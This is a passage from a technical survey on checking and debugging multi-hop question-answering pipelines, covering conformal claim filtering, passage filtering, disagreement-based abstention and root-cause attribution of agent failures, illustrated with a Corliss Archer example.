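Some errors leave no false statement to check. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that both people and models had more trouble detecting omitted steps in chains of reasoning than invented facts or contradictions. For example, if the first sub-question omits "the film", every later statement about Joan Caulfield can still be true. A verifier has to compare the steps with the original question to notice the omission, and GraphRail uses its question graph for this comparison.

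### What support does not establish

Most of these verifiers test groundedness, so SAFE or GraphRail should accept the false sub-answer "Chief of Staff" if a retrieved document supports it. Checking a second source may reveal a conflict, unless that source copied the first.

Finding that a sub-answer is supported also doesn't show that the pipeline used it. A verifier would approve both sub-answers in the flawless-looking run described earlier, even if the recomposing model hadn't used them.

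Repairing steps can make the written reasoning a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer. In Yuan and colleagues' ablation on HotpotQA, adding the repairs reduced the share of steps with a violation from 37.6% to 9.1%, while exact matches stayed at about 44%. The model may have revised its explanations and kept its answers, but the stable match rate could also result from some answers improving while others got worse. To distinguish the two, an auditor would have to apply a replacement test to the repaired steps.

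## Filtering out claims or withholding the answer

A verifier's score affects the user only if the pipeline acts on it. SAFE has the answering model rewrite a rejected step. A simpler response is to remove what looks unreliable: a claim from the finished answer, a passage from the search results, or the whole answer, in which case the user sees "I don't know". Any such filter will sometimes remove something true, so the developer needs to know how often that happens and how often the filter lets something false through.

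### Choosing a threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting a threshold so that errors stay below a chosen rate. In the simplest version, split conformal prediction, the developer sets aside some labelled examples (the calibration set) and uses them only to set the threshold.

Suppose a pipeline splits each answer into claims and gives each claim a confidence score from 0 to 1. The score can come from a step verifier, or from counting how often the model repeats the claim when it answers again. The developer wants at most 10% of filtered answers to contain a false claim, and has a calibration set of 99 questions like those users ask. The procedure is:

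1. **Label the claims.** People mark every claim in the 99 answers as true or false.
2. **Find what each answer needed.** For each answer, the developer finds the lowest threshold that would have removed all its false claims, which is the score of its highest-scoring false claim. If an answer states with a score of 0.64 that Shirley Temple was Secretary of State, and its other claims are true, this number is 0.64. An answer with no false claims gets zero. The literature calls this number the nonconformity score.
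3. **Take the 90th smallest.** The developer sorts the 99 numbers and uses the 90th as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. **Filter new answers.** The pipeline deletes every claim that scores 0.80 or less.

The guarantee assumes only that the 99 calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning any order of the 100 is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new answer's number is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, and in those cases the threshold removes all the false claims.

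With n calibration examples and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest number, where the brackets mean rounding up. The chance that a filtered answer contains no false claim is at least 1 − α. If no two of the numbers are equal, this chance is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

This argument holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the filter then meets its target only by deleting most of the text. Even with decent scores, the filter can delete the answer to the question. For example, if "Shirley Temple portrayed Corliss Archer" scores 0.93 and "Temple was Chief of Protocol" scores 0.75, it keeps the first claim and deletes the second.

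Strict targets also need more examples. With 50 examples and a 1% error rate, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 50.49, which rounds up to 51. Because there are only 50 numbers to choose from, the filter can guarantee that error rate only by deleting everything.

### Keeping the argument intact

Mohri and Hashimoto introduced this kind of claim filter in 2024. It judges each claim separately, which suits a biography, where a wrong birthplace doesn't make a list of films wrong. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* that it is less suited to a chain of reasoning. In their main example, the filter deletes the second step of a solution but keeps the third, which refers to it.

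The same could happen with the Corliss Archer question. Suppose the answer consists of three claims: Temple played the role, Temple was Chief of Protocol, and therefore the woman who played the role was Chief of Protocol. If the first claim scores too low, a filter that scores each claim separately can delete it and keep the conclusion, so the reader gets a true conclusion but can't see why it is true.

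Rubin-Toles and colleagues propose a stricter standard, coherent factuality, under which each claim must follow from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. A language model first draws a deducibility graph, in which an arrow from one claim to another means that the first logically supports the second, not that it causes it.

The filter then chooses among subgraphs instead of single claims. It sets a limit on risk, selects the claims within the limit, and removes any claim that relies on a missing one. For an answer with n claims, raising the limit step by step gives at most n + 1 subgraphs. The method records the risk limit at which an error first appears in the subgraph for each calibration answer, then sets the final limit from these values with the same quantile rule as before. In the example above, deleting the claim that Temple played the role would also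 delete the conclusion.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues estimated each claim's risk by having GPT-4 write five alternative answers and counting how often the claim appeared in them. Their better version averages a claim's own risk with the median risk of the claims that depend on it.

With 50 calibration examples, the filter achieved 90% coherent factuality on competition mathematics problems while keeping close to 80% of the claims, and 85% while keeping nearly 90%. The single-claim filter missed its targets when judged by the stricter standard. Running that filter first and then removing unsupported claims produced coherent answers, but often deleted more than the target required.

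An error-free output may still stop before it reaches a conclusion. At a permitted error rate of 10%, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained the correct final answer, the same share as with the single-claim filter.

The method also needs a usable graph. All ten of the GPT-4o graphs the researchers checked met their definition, but only four of ten from Llama 3.1 70B did. GPT-4o also struggled with long arguments. For biographies, the graphs made no sense and contained cycles, because most facts about a person don't depend on one another. A decomposed pipeline has an advantage because its structure already shows which answers feed into which sub-questions.

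### How much of the answer survives

Later studies found that much less text survives filtering. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, applied the coherent filter to 202 mathematics problems whose GPT-5-mini solutions averaged 7.3 claims. At an error rate of 3%, the filter kept an average of 0.73 claims per problem, or about a tenth. The paper reports that the filter removes up to 60% of true claims, well below the loss this count implies.

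This is partly because only 18.8% of the solutions contained an error, so a developer who accepted a 19% error rate would not have to delete anything. To reach 3%, the filter has to remove the errors from most of the flawed solutions. It can't identify which solutions are flawed, so it cuts sound ones too.

The rest of the loss comes from poor scores. Scoring a claim by how often it recurs penalises correct but unusual reasoning. In one published case, the filter deleted all 12 claims in a solution, though every one was true, because the model rarely chose the same technique again. The filter could delete a rare fact about an obscure actress for the same reason.

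Hittesdorf and colleagues instead trained a scorer on about 30 features of each claim, which kept nine of the 12. At a target error rate of 3%, it kept 1.76 claims per problem, more than twice as many as before but only about a quarter of the text. On this dataset, it met four of the eight targets from 3% to 10%, missing the 3% target by at most half a percentage point. At 1% and 2%, it rejected every claim.

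Much of the new scorer's confidence comes from the structure of the argument. For one rescued claim, about 60% of the score came from its position in the chain and its connections to other claims. Hittesdorf and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may work less well on reasoning that is well structured but wrong. One example is the run that names Janet Waldo and then looks up her career, which has the same structure as the correct run.

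The coherent filter does no better on question answering than on mathematics. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, report that it kept an average of 17% of claims on a set of world-knowledge questions, and often kept none. They propose stopping the model's reasoning as soon as a calibrated risk score crosses the threshold. This method kept 25% of claims at a 10% error rate and 14% at a 5% error rate.

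Stopping the reasoning early may do less damage than filtering it afterwards. On grade-school mathematics, 70% of Llama 3.1 8B's originally correct answers became wrong when it continued from filtered reasoning, compared with 16% when it stopped at the threshold. Wang and colleagues judged correctness against an answer from a further round of reasoning, so the exact figures are uncertain.

They also offer the opposite guarantee, a 90% probability that the output includes every true claim. On the world-knowledge questions, this version removed only about 10% of the claims and left about one false claim for every two answers. It would suit a reader who plans to check the steps rather than trust them.

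Standard metrics can hide how much a filter removes, because they count an empty answer, which contains no false claims, as a success. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measures how often the output keeps at least one claim, and whether it still contains enough correct information to answer the question. Filters with strict targets did poorly on these measures for biographies, mathematics and ordinary search questions. Larger models did not reliably produce better scores. A 184-million-parameter model that checks whether a document implies a claim did about as well as language models that needed more than 100 times as much computation.

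*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns that having a language model fill the gaps left by filtering can bring false claims back. In Rubin-Toles and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 made errors in 28% of its original solutions. When the researchers gave it a coherent filtered version with a target error rate of 5% and asked it to complete the solution, the error rate fell to 10%. This was still twice the target, because the guarantee doesn't cover newly written text. With the single-claim filter, whose output is harder to build on, the error rate was 26%.

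### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over similar questions. If half of the questions concern famous people and half obscure ones, the filter could leave false claims in 2% of answers about famous people and 18% of answers about obscure people, and still meet its target. A user who asks about an obscure actress would be wrong to assume a 10% risk. Hittesdorf and colleagues make the same point about groups of users or topics. A developer can calibrate separately for each group, but needs enough labelled examples from each.

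The guarantee also covers only truth, as judged by the people who labelled the calibration set, not faithfulness. Filtering can make a record less faithful. If two errors about Janet Waldo cancel out and the final answer is correct, a filter on individual claims may delete both false steps and keep the answer. The user then sees a true claim without the evidence of how the pipeline reached it. An auditor should therefore keep the unfiltered record, even if the user never sees it.

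### When the questions or the model change

Exchangeability fails when the calibration examples no longer resemble the ones in use. Chen and colleagues tested this by calibrating filters for several small open models on 50 examples of claims that GPT-4 had written. The share of error-free outputs could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics. Some scorers still met the target, though which ones depended on the model, and they kept far fewer true claims.

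The researchers also replaced between 10% and 50% of the true claims in test answers with plausible false ones. The share of error-free outputs fell sharply as they replaced more claims. Adding false claims to the calibration set brought that share back to the target if false claims were at least as common there as in the test set, but then many more outputs were empty. A pipeline could face the same problem if its search engine started to return worse pages after calibration.

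Even a change of settings can be enough. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and models the same but varied the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the numerical precision of the models' weights. Their questions were multiple-choice, so their procedure keeps a set of plausible options instead of a set of claims, but it chooses the threshold in the same way.

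On one hard benchmark, eight small models ran with 4-bit weights at a temperature of 0.5. When calibration used the same settings, the retained options included the right one 90.2% of the time, close to the 90% target. When calibration used other settings, the average fell to 63.9%, with a worst case of 50.8%. On other benchmarks, the same kind of mismatch did little harm or made the procedure more cautious than necessary, so a developer can't predict the effect without testing.

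Doula and Mühlhäuser consider calibrating under every setting that might be used and adopting the most cautious threshold. This gives protection whichever of those settings is used, but it retains more options. A claim filter would similarly use the highest of the thresholds, which would delete still more text. Recalibrating after each change keeps more of the answer but requires new labels, since a new model writes new claims.

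### Filtering passages before the model reads them

A pipeline can also filter its evidence, removing irrelevant passages so that the model can't misread them. Many systems score each retrieved passage separately and drop the low-scoring ones. Kumar found that this fails on multi-hop questions, because it removes passages needed for the answer.

His filter first rewrites the question as a statement that leaves out the answer. For the Corliss Archer question, this might be "the woman who portrayed Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* held a government position". An entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another, then scores each passage against the statement. The film's page names the actress but not her office, and Temple's biography gives her office but doesn't connect her to the role. Neither passage implies the statement on its own, so both score poorly.

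The table gives the filter's AUC for separating needed passages from irrelevant ones. It also gives Qwen2.5-1.5B's exact-match percentage when it answered from the top five passages, the filtered passages, or only the needed passages.

| Dataset | AUC | No filter | Filtered | Needed passages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.643 | 47.0 | 33.6 | 55.0 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.523 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 42.2 |
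| MuSiQue (matches for two-hop questions only) | 0.560 | 20.9 | 9.7 | 40.9 |

On SQuAD, a set of single-hop questions, the same filter had an AUC of 0.927. The paper's headline figure of 0.951 comes from a version that puts the correct answer in the statement, which a working system couldn't do. Even that version reached only 0.614 to 0.669 on the multi-hop datasets.

Lowering the threshold doesn't help. Even at the most permissive setting Kumar tried, only 16% of the HotpotQA passages that contained the answer passed the filter, because each passage lacks half of the argument. When he gave the entailment model both needed passages and a statement that included the answer, the average probability of entailment was 0.54. With one needed and one irrelevant passage, it was 0.13, although the combined text was longer.

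Scoring passages in pairs raised the AUC on HotpotQA to 0.811, but the highest-scoring pair was the right one only 44.4% of the time, and answers were no more accurate than without a filter. On two-hop MuSiQue questions, answers with pair scoring were significantly less accurate than without a filter. None of the practical filters in the study significantly improved accuracy over keeping all five passages, although the last column of the table shows that a perfect filter would help considerably.

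Kumar also reports that filtering single passages hurts stronger models more. On HotpotQA, the loss relative to the best practical alternative grew from 4.6 points for a 0.5-billion-parameter model to 19.4 points for a 3-billion-parameter model. On MuSiQue, however, the loss peaked at 11.2 points for the middle-sized model and fell to 8.1 for the largest, so the pattern holds on only two of the three datasets.

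A decomposed pipeline can repair the filter with the sub-questions it already produces. Temple's biography can't support a statement about the woman who played Corliss Archer, but it does support "Shirley Temple held a government position". Kumar tested this on later hops in MuSiQue. The AUC for finding the right passage was 0.546, close to chance, with the original question and 0.840 with the dataset's own sub-question. With the sub-question, it stayed above 0.80 for questions of two, three and four hops.

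Automatic decomposition achieved much less. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote sub-questions from the original question alone, the AUC was 0.533. Adding the top search result to its input raised the AUC to 0.637, about 31% of the way from 0.546 to 0.840. The gain was limited to two-hop questions, where the AUC was 0.710, and disappeared when the top result was irrelevant. The prompt asked for only one follow-up question, which may explain the failure on longer chains.

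The dataset's sub-questions had the correct earlier answers filled in, but a working pipeline may fill in a wrong one. If the first step had produced Janet Waldo, the filter would look for a passage about Waldo's government career and might discard Temple's biography, making the error harder to correct. Kumar measured how well the repaired filter ranks passages but did not test whether it improves the final answers. Given what happened with pairs of passages, a developer should run that test before using the filter.

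### Withholding the answer when two attempts disagree

Abstention withholds the whole answer and needs no scores for individual claims. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* proposes disagreement-based abstention, which asks a model the question directly and again through sub-questions, then returns "I don't know" if the two final answers differ in meaning. The idea is that a model tends to give the same answer both times when it has learned the fact, while an invented answer is more likely to change with how the question is asked.

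It tested nine models on 1,433 questions from six multi-hop datasets, without retrieval. In the decomposed attempt, the model answered the sub-questions either all in one call or each in a separate call that did not contain the original question. A language model judged whether two answers meant the same thing.

The experiment also measured how decomposition affected accuracy. For the six open-weight models, which have 7 to 72 billion parameters, accuracy rose by an average of about 11 points across the datasets with a single call and about 10 points with separate calls. For GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell by about 1 point with a single call and about 3 points with separate calls.

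The gains depended heavily on the questions. On Bamboogle, a small set of two-hop questions, Qwen2.5-72B improved from 31.7% to 58.5% with a single call. On HotpotQA, none of the nine models gained more than 4.6 points from either form. GPT-5.1 lost 7.8 points on MuSiQue when it answered the sub-questions separately. The paper suggests that stronger models already carry out the necessary steps unprompted, so decomposition is mainly useful for checking their direct answers.

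The next table shows how well the check detects GPT-5.1's wrong direct answers. It compares the single-call form of the check with asking the model "Are you sure?", and with abstaining if either method flags the answer. The third column gives the F1 score of a system that always abstains, calculated from the error rate in the same way as for the verifier that flags every run.

| Dataset | Wrong direct answers (%) | Always abstain | "Are you sure?" | Disagreement | Either |
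|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 15.4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| CRAG | 35.0 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| FRAMES | 27.6 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| HotpotQA | 26.3 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Mintaka | 13.8 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| MuSiQue | 46.1 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

On Bamboogle, disagreement flagged about 12 of 19 wrong answers and only about two right ones. Withholding the flagged answers would raise GPT-5.1's accuracy on the questions it still answered from 85% to about 94%. On CRAG, disagreement flagged only about 23 of 57 wrong answers, because the model often gave the same wrong answer both ways. Asking "Are you sure?" worked better there, and combining the two methods worked best, which suggests that they catch different errors.

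As with the verifiers, a high F1 means little when most answers are wrong. For Qwen3-8B, disagreement had an F1 between 0.87 and 0.93 on the six datasets, but the model's direct answers were wrong 75% to 88% of the time, so always abstaining would score between 0.86 and 0.94. The AUCs, from 0.65 to 0.82, show that disagreement still predicts wrong answers better than chance.

The comparison with self-consistency, which samples several direct answers and measures their agreement, is also closer than the first results suggest. In the first version of that test, the model abstained only if fewer than four of seven answers agreed, and this rule missed most errors. With the best threshold, usually six or seven, self-consistency did better than disagreement for Gemini 2.5 Pro (F1 of 0.67 against 0.61 over three datasets), but disagreement remained better for the three weaker models in this comparison.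 Choosing the threshold on the test questions gave self-consistency some advantage.

The single-call form uses 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer, compared with 1.3 times for "Are you sure?" and 6.5 times for self-consistency. A decomposition pipeline already produces the decomposed answer, so it would need only one direct answer and a comparison. But in a pipeline that searches for evidence, the two answers may differ because the search found something the model didn't know. The experiment doesn't show how often abstaining would then discard a correct answer.

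Another limitation is that the researchers verified every decomposition by hand, so a bad sub-question could not cause a disagreement. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-72B wrote valid decompositions for 103 of 120 questions. The paper doesn't report how well abstention works with Qwen's decompositions, but the 17 invalid ones could produce false alarms, or hide errors if both attempts misread the question in the same way.

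When the direct and decomposed answers disagree, choosing the decomposed one rarely solves the problem. Both answers were wrong in about 67% of the disagreements from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In other disagreements, decomposition introduced the error. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date when asked directly when the cover artist of *The Savage Frontier* was born. When it answered in steps, it named the wrong artist and then gave that man's birth date, the same kind of mistake as looking up Janet Waldo's career.

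Agreement is also weaker evidence if the pipeline can bypass its steps. A recomposing model that ignores its sub-answers and recalls "Secretary of State" from training will probably give the same answer when asked directly, because it would be recalling the same fact both times. Before relying on agreement, a developer should use a replacement test to check that the decomposed answer depends on its sub-answers.

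## Tracing a wrong answer to the step that caused it

Withholding a bad answer protects the user, but the developer still has to find out what went wrong. Root-cause attribution, also called failure attribution, searches the trajectory of a failed run for the step that caused the failure. Suppose the pipeline names Janet Waldo as the actress, finds that she held no office, and answers "none". The user notices that the final answer is wrong, but the first sub-answer caused the error.

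### The earliest decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the definition that much later work uses. Let Z(τ) be 1 if trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the mistaken action at step t with a correct one, leave everything before it unchanged, and adjust the later steps to match. If the result is τ⁽ᵗ⁾, the mistake is decisive when

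Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

The root cause is the decisive error with the smallest t.

The definition specifies the earliest such error because correcting a later step can also fix the final answer, and replacing the final answer with the right one always does. For example, changing "Waldo held no office" to "Chief of Protocol" would probably make the final answer right. But that step correctly answered the question it received, and the error came from the earlier step about the actress.

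The first visible error may not be the one that caused the wrong answer. It may be harmless. For example, a pipeline could misdate *Kiss and Tell* to 1946, still find Shirley Temple, and fail later for another reason. The first visible error may also result from an earlier error that went unnoticed, as when a search for Waldo's government career finds nothing.

Zhang and colleagues' definition assumes that the steps after the correction go right, which is hard to ensure in a real re-run because the agent can make a new mistake. Suppose the model also wrongly remembers Temple as Secretary of State. Correcting "Waldo" to "Temple" then produces a different wrong answer. The first sub-answer is still the root cause by definition, but in a re-run the earliest correction that produces the right answer is to the second sub-answer.

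### Tracing the Corliss Archer failure

A developer can trace a failure as follows:

1. **Log the inputs.** For every step, the pipeline records its output and which earlier outputs it used. Factored decomposition makes this easy, because the placeholder in "What government position did [answer 1] hold?" names the source.
2. **Build the dependency graph.** The developer draws an arrow from each output to every step that used it.
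3. **Select suspects.** Following the arrows back from the wrong answer leaves out steps that could not have affected it. A verifier can shorten the list further.
4. **Replace and re-run.** The developer corrects one suspect at a time and runs the later steps again, several times. For comparison, the developer also re-runs them with the original output in place.
5. **Rank.** A suspect's effect is the difference between the two success rates. Among suspects with a clear effect, the developer looks for the earliest one that was itself a mistake.

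The earlier example pipeline, in which the final answer follows the second sub-answer 80% of the time, shows why the last step needs care. The table gives the share of re-runs that would end in a correct answer. The middle column covers re-runs in which the model answers the same sub-question again.

| Step | Original output kept | Answered again | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sub-answer, "Janet Waldo" | 16% | 77% | 84% |
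| Second sub-answer, "held no office" | 12% | 16% | 92% |

Correcting the second sub-answer has the larger effect (80 points versus 68) because less can go wrong after it. A developer who ranked the steps by effect alone would therefore blame the wrong one.

The middle column separates the two. Asking again who played Corliss Archer adds 61 points, while asking again about Waldo's career adds only 4, because that question is about the wrong person. This works only if the mistake is occasional, not something the model has learned.

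*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) looks for the step that caused a wrong answer by repeating steps. Repeating an early step also repeats everything after it, so even an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore attributes the error to the latest step whose repetition has a statistically detectable effect. In the example, this is the first sub-answer, unless the developer runs enough repetitions to detect the 4-point effect of the second.

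### A published example

*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces a failure by a team of agents that had to count the films appearing in two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table of films. At step 16, another used it to compare the rankings. At step 19, the team answered five, but the correct answer was six.

The error path runs through steps 12, 16 and 19. The table from step 12 was right, with *Demon Slayer* tenth in the domestic ranking and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, the agent left out *Demon Slayer* and put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten. Step 19 repeated the resulting count. DeFA, the system the paper introduces, attributed the error to step 16, as the human annotators had.

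Comparing each step's input with its output was enough to find the fault here. DeFA did not re-run anything, but one could easily test this by adding *Demon Slayer* to the comparison at step 16 and checking whether step 19 changes to six.

### Five methods from 2026

*CausalFlow* comes closest to the procedure above, because it replaces steps and checks the outcome. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) also uses re-runs, but to find out which types of error lead to which others. DeFA, CHIEF (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*) and the method proposed in *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) work from the record alone.

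| Method | Source of the graph | What it re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| CausalFlow | Logged steps, treated as one chain | Program code; for other tasks, a model predicts the outcome |
| EDGE | Order and frequency of error types across many runs | The agent's later reasoning, with tool outputs unchanged |
| CHIEF | A model's division of the log into subtasks, agents and steps | Nothing |
| DeFA | Rules for matching messages, plus a model's reading of the log | Nothing |
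| SIRCA | A model's reading of the log, starting from a user's complaint | Nothing |

**CausalFlow** has a language model write three corrections for every step except the last. It gives a step a score of 1 if any of its corrections makes the failed run succeed, then keeps the successful correction that changes the least text. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. The rate was 52.4% on school mathematics, 44.5% on medical browsing, 41.2% on coding and 21.9% on SealQA Hard, a set of difficult web questions. Two baselines that rewrite the whole answer repaired about 17% on SealQA Hard, but 56% and 80% on coding. The datasets don't label the step that caused each failure, so these figures measure repairs, not whether CausalFlow found the right step.

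The results for web questions deserve the most caution. For these, CausalFlow had a model predict whether the corrected run would succeed instead of repeating the searches. It also showed the correct answer to the model writing the corrections, but told it not to use the answer directly. In a test on 21 SealQA runs, hiding the answer lowered the share of corrections judged successful from 62.6% to 41.4%. A model that is shown "Chief of Protocol" can work backwards to Temple, which a developer can't do when the answer is unknown.

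**EDGE** looks for several errors in each run. It proposes a link from error type A to type B if A usually comes first and B is more common in runs that contain A. To test the link, it rewrites the step where A first appeared, has the agent continue, and has a language model judge whether B still occurs. One link that passed this test was from formatting errors to failures in handling context. The detector uses a graph that combines the links that passed with strong correlations that intervention did not confirm. After a first pass over a run, it checks for error types that are likely to follow the ones it found, based on the graph.

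Hou and colleagues tested EDGE on two datasets of failed runs, TRAIL and MAST, comparing the same models with and without a graph. On TRAIL's general-assistant runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 for error types rose from 33.5 to 42.1 with the graph, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 37.1 to 30.3. A random graph of comparable size did worse than the learned one for four of five open-weight models, so the links seem to help. Finding where an error occurred is much harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro got both type and location right only 15.3% of the time on the general-assistant runs and 2.0% on coding runs.

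The best MAST score in EDGE's main comparison, a weighted F1 of 41.6, is lower than a detector would get by reporting every error type in every run. About 30.5% of the possible labels are positive, so that detector would score at least 46.7.

EDGE's re-runs would also miss the main effect of the error in the Corliss Archer run. The re-runs keep all tool outputs fixed, so even with "Waldo" corrected to "Temple", the agent would still have search results about Waldo's career. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers only errors that spread through the agent's reasoning.

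**CHIEF** has a language model divide the log into subtasks and write a checklist for each, covering its goal, preconditions, key evidence and criteria for success. It works back from the last subtask, looking for failures, and then examines the agents and steps inside the failed subtasks. Four checks decide which suspect to blame:

- If a step received sound inputs and produced a wrong output, the fault is its own.
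- If the agents went round in a loop, CHIEF blames the planner for repeating the same command, or the agent carrying out the plan if the planner kept trying sensible alternatives.
- If a bad value came from an earlier step, CHIEF follows it back to where a sound input first became a wrong output.
- If a later step repaired the damage, CHIEF drops the suspect.

In the Corliss Archer run, the third check should lead from "held no office" back to "Janet Waldo".

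To link steps, **DeFA** has a language model write rules for matching messages, such as a tool request and its result, and an ordinary program applies them. A model also identifies where a step used earlier content. DeFA then lists suspicious steps, traces their sources and effects in a second graph, and has a model choose the decisive step. For long runs, it reads one segment in full alongside summaries of the others.

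**SIRCA** starts from a user's complaint, or from a substitute built from information about the failure. A model gives each candidate step a role. In one example, an agent assumes at step 5 that a parameter is 40, calculates with it at step 12 and shows the user a wrong result at step 20. The user points out that the configured value is 42. SIRCA labels step 5 the origin, step 12 propagation and step 20 manifestation. It also has labels for errors the agent later corrected and for necessary actions it never took.

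SIRCA imitates a re-run by deleting suspected causes from the graph and calculating how much this weakens the paths to the complaint. A model also estimates whether a proposed repair would be enough. Both figures depend on the model's reading of the record, so an error in that reading affects them too.

### Accuracy on Who&When

The main benchmark is Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues built from 184 failure logs. Automatically generated teams of agents produced 126 of the logs, and one hand-built system produced the other 58, which are mostly longer. Their best method found the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. The table gives exact step accuracy for the newer methods. Some figures are calculated from published subset scores or relative improvements.

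| Method and model | Generated teams (%) | Hand-built system (%) | All 184 logs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIEF, DeepSeek-V3.2, given the correct answer | 52.0 | 29.3 | 44.8 |
| CHIEF, DeepSeek-V3.2, without it | 45.6 | 29.3 | 40.5 |
| SIRCA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.4 | 24.1 | 38.0 |
| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | – | – | 52.7 |

The rows use different models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. When Jiang and colleagues ran CHIEF themselves, it scored only about 32.5% on the generated teams. Their other three baselines were simple prompts, and the best of them scored about 21% on the hand-built system.

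Wang and colleagues compared CHIEF with eight baselines. CHIEF beat GraphTracer, a fine-tuned model, by about two points on the generated teams and by less than one on the hand-built system, where one point is about half a log. FAMAS scored 41.4% on the hand-built system, much better than CHIEF. It repeats the whole task many times and analyses how the runs differ, which took about 432,000 tokens per log, compared with 55,000 for CHIEF.

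DeFA beat the best of its seven baselines by 7.6 to 9.8 points, depending on the model. Removing the graph's propagation links while keeping the same candidate steps lowered accuracy from 52.7% to 40.2%. On the longest logs, with 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the right step only 17.2% of the time.

Much of DeFA's advantage disappears if it is enough to find a step close to the labelled one. With GLM-5.2, DeFA came within three steps of the labelled step in 71.7% of logs, compared with 68.5% for a single prompt containing the whole log. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the single prompt did better, at 72.8% against 69.0%. A developer who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway may not need the graph.

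### Luck and restored states

A failed run may succeed by chance when repeated. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a dataset of failures in which unguided re-runs succeeded 6.9% of the time. At that rate, if attempts are independent, a run would succeed at least once in three tries about 19% of the time even if every correction to the step were useless. CausalFlow's score counts any success among three corrections and includes no comparison with unguided re-runs, so it could mark some steps as causes by chance.

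*ReplayRCA* uses a control to account for retries that succeed by chance. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The original agent then continues five times from the replacement and five times from its own action, and the score is the difference in success rates. On 62 failures in simulated back-office tasks, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points. With five continuations, the success rate can only change in steps of 20 points, so a developer needs more continuations to detect a small effect. A repair can also score well without correcting the earliest cause.

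A re-run must also start from the same state as the original. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states in a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state five times and continued with a fixed sequence of actions instead of a model. The five copies always agreed with each other but differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tools' failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The saved states had omitted the position of the random number generator, and restoring it removed the differences. None of the differences changed the final result, but comparing the copies only with each other would not have revealed the fault.

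Search pipelines have a similar problem because web pages and rankings change. Saving the original results helps only partly, because correcting "Waldo" to "Temple" produces a new query, which has no saved results.

### When two steps share the blame

Suppose the pipeline fails only if the model gives "Waldo" as a sub-answer and a verifier accepts it. Correcting either step would prevent the failure, so each looks fully responsible. The earliest-error rule attributes the failure to the sub-answer, although the verifier might be easier to fix.

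Shah divides the blame with the Shapley value, which averages a step's contribution over the possible combinations of the other steps. Let v(S) be the failure rate when the steps in S keep their original outputs and the rest run again. With two steps, the first one's share is

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

If each step goes wrong 30% of the time when re-run, v(∅) is 0.09, v({1}) and v({2}) are 0.30, and v({1, 2}) is 1, so each step's share is 0.455. In a synthetic test of this kind, Shah estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third step. Shah validated the method only on synthetic examples, and estimating the shares takes many re-runs.

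Conversely, correcting one step at a time can miss errors when a run contains two that are each enough to make it fail. If a question needs the offices of two actresses and the pipeline gets both wrong, the final answer will still be wrong after either one is corrected. CausalFlow would give both sub-answers a score of zero. A developer has to correct them together, as SIRCA does in theory by evaluating combinations of up to three repairs.

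### Untested links and single-culprit labels

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading a finished record isn't enough to distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. They want evidence from an actual re-run, or from a method validated against re-runs. CHIEF, DeFA and SIRCA don't meet this standard, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a link invented by the model can distort CHIEF's diagnosis.

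Even a logged link shows only that a step received an output, not that the step used it. If the recomposing model doesn't use its sub-answers, correcting "Janet Waldo" wouldn't change the final answer, even though the log links the two.

Accuracy on Who&When can't show whether the links are real, because its labels also come from people reading records. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the 184 logs and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first-round labels. They resolved these by discussion and named one agent and one step for each log. Canale and Soulis object that such a benchmark marks a different but equally effective repair as wrong.

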